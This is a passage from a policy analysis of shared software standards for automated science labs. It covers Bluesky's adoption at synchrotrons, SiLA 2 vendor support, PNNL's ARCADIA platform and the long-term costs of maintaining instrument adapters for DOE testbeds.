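Bluesky has spread widely. In undated slides, Caswell listed it in use on 26 of the 28 beamlines NSLS-II then had and at all five of DOE's X-ray light sources, though some had it on only one or two instruments. Allan's *Bluesky* (2024) reported significant adoption at five DOE light sources and at facilities in Australia, Germany, South Korea and the UK. *Mamba* (2022) reported that the team building China's HEPS synchrotron compared Bluesky with several rivals and judged it the best value. Brazil's SIRIUS synchrotron is now working to standardize Bluesky across its beamlines, judging by the title of Torquato's September 2026 talk, *Bluesky at SIRIUS*.

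Bluesky succeeded partly because nobody had to adopt all of it. Caswell says other facilities took it up "piecemeal," adapting or replacing the parts that didn't suit them. The disadvantage is that two facilities using Bluesky may still store data or control detectors differently.

Even with a successful standard, facilities have a lot of local work to do. Rakitin, who works at NSLS-II, says engineers still need to connect Bluesky's remote-control service separately at each beamline and configure the hardware for fast scans in each scientific field. Some facilities also prefer their own software. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland was evaluating Bluesky in 2024, but it has also developed its own control system, BEC.

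Argonne, Brookhaven and SLAC all have X-ray facilities that use Bluesky. A robot skill that worked with Bluesky could be used with instruments at three of the four lead laboratories with less new software. An adapter between Bluesky and Oak Ridge's INTERSECT would be a sensible early product for TRACE. But Bluesky mainly coordinates motors and detectors, whose commands are easier to standardize than a robot's grip on an unfamiliar vial. Its adoption at several laboratories is therefore better evidence that TRACE's interfaces can be shared than that MAESTRO's skills can.

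SiLA 2, the communication standard for laboratory instruments, depends more on manufacturers. Shortly after its release, companies were asking to use it, but customers were still waiting for the first products that fully supported it, according to Scientific Computing World's *Supporting standards*. The Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening (SLAS) now publishes a rating of 4 out of 5 for SiLA's adoption and 3 for vendor support, which means that major manufacturers have adopted it. A 5 would mean that all manufacturers had. SLAS invites regular users to submit ratings, so the scores may leave out people who tried SiLA and gave up.

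For *Assessment and pilot lab automation solution for pRED Building 12*, a master's thesis supervised partly by the drug company Roche, Berger surveyed manufacturers at a 2024 trade fair and found growing support for SiLA 2. Berger used SiLA 2 to connect a balance, a pH meter and a robot arm, though older instruments were harder to adapt. The interviews suggested that manufacturers respond strongly to customer demand, and Berger advised Roche to ask for SiLA 2 when buying equipment.

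Automation leads at Roche, Bayer and several other organizations have signed a letter of intent to require open connections on new equipment, according to UniteLabs, a company that supports the standard and has a commercial interest in it. DOE's 17 laboratories could write a similar requirement into their purchase contracts. This would cost little and might do more to promote shared interfaces than paying engineers to write adapters afterward.

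### Existing systems and the cost of upkeep

One argument against building more shared infrastructure is that laboratories already have their own systems. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which leads none of the four projects, is building a platform called ARCADIA (Agentic Robotics and Curated AI Data for Intelligent Autonomy). It connects AI agents, robots and a common data store, and will capture provenance automatically. At set checkpoints, scientists confirm that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before the work continues.

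PNNL (2026) says it is investing more than $5 million a year of its own money in platforms, equipment and expertise for autonomous science. That is at least twice what each DOE project would get a year from an equal split. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the laboratory also has a $47 million automated system from Ginkgo Bioworks, which is more than DOE plans to spend on all four testbeds.

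PNNL is building ARCADIA so that its researchers don't create a separate system for every project. DOE wants to avoid the same duplication across the country, but a laboratory that already has its own shared system has less reason to help build a national one. Switching to TRACE's software would mean moving data and retraining staff, and other laboratories would get much of the benefit.

It would be more realistic to connect the two systems, for example by giving ARCADIA's instruments contracts that TRACE's software can read. PNNL says ARCADIA is still "evolving from an emerging capability," so this would probably be easier now than in 2029.

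AI may also weaken the case for a shared interface by making adapters easier to write. Berger used the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to convert instrument manuals into SiLA's format. The results were promising but needed manual checks, and current models are much better at programming. If an AI agent can write an adapter in an hour, reducing the number of adapters from 100 to 25 saves far less work than it used to. But someone still has to test each adapter on a real instrument, and laboratories still need to agree on what "sample loaded" means.

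Someone then has to maintain the software. A manufacturer may change an instrument's commands in a routine update and break its adapter. If each of the 25 adapters in the TRACE example needs two weeks of repairs a year, the total is 50 weeks, or about one full-time engineer. At the $400,000 a year assumed earlier, that is a small expense for DOE but a hard one to cover for a project whose grant has ended.

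NSF requires its cloud laboratories to plan for continued operation after their awards. DOE's slides, bulletin and October announcement do not say who will maintain the testbeds' software after the projects end.

Bluesky has a more secure source of support because NSLS-II needs it to run experiments every day, so repairing it is part of operating the facility. The Advanced Light Source, the Canadian Light Source and the Australian Synchrotron also contribute to Bluesky, according to *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025). Allan says Diamond Light Source in the UK had several full-time staff working on it for more than two years. TRACE's interfaces would have similarly secure support if Oak Ridge used them to run its own automated laboratories.
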